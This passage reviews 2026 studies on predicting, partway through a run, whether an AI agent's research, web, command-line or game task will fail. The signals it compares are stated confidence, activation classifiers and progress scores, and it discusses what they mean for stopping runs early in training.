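In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five models on difficult research questions, most of which required long web searches. They measured the models' stated confidence and several signals based on the probabilities of the words the models produced. At the end of a run, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal scored above 0.60.

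The researchers attribute much of the gap to changes of direction. On one set of questions, 87% of runs included at least one explicit switch to a new approach, with an average of 8.5 switches per run. Low confidence halfway through a run may reflect an approach that the agent is about to abandon. A penalty for stalled progress has the same problem, since an agent can hit several dead ends before it finds the approach that succeeds.

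If a trainer had stopped every run with confidence below 80% at the halfway point, about 68% of the stopped runs would have been ones that were going to fail. Given the overall failure rate of 62%, the rule would have stopped about 62% of the failing runs, but also nearly half the runs that were going to succeed. Waiting until the end and restarting runs with low final confidence gave better results for the same number of steps.

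Early signals were more useful when agents worked at the command line, where AUROC at the halfway point ranged from 0.655 to 0.781. Li and colleagues suggest that earlier actions matter more there because they change files and settings, which an abandoned web search does not.

A model's internal activations can reveal more about whether it will fail than its stated confidence does. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict failure from the activations of three small models as they played a crafting game and shopped in WebShop. In the best case, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.86 after the first round, but in another it was close to chance for two rounds. They set the thresholds so that about 90% of the runs that would succeed could continue. Stopping the runs the classifiers flagged reduced the text the models generated by up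 to 60.2%.

These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues because the signals and tasks were different. The crafting and shopping runs lasted at most 20 rounds, while the web searches could use up to 80 tool calls. The classifiers may also have partly learned to recognize hard tasks, which wouldn't help a trainer choose between two attempts at the same task. In ALFWorld, the method saved 10.7% with one model and only 1–4% with another.

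*Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares attempts at the same task. A language model scored unfinished software repairs against criteria written for each task, such as whether the agent had found the relevant code. In the training experiments, these scores agreed with the final results on only about 60–65% of pairs of attempts. Even so, agents trained on the scores of unfinished runs solved 51.6% of the test problems, compared with 49.7% for agents trained on complete runs, and used about half as much generated text. Progress scores can therefore be good enough for training but too unreliable for deciding which runs are hopeless.

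Predictions of failure also depend on the agent's current skill. Early in training, the penalized agent in ALFWorld failed most of its episodes, so predicting that any given episode would fail was usually right. Ending those episodes early would have saved computation but also removed much of the long searching from which the agent later learned to succeed.
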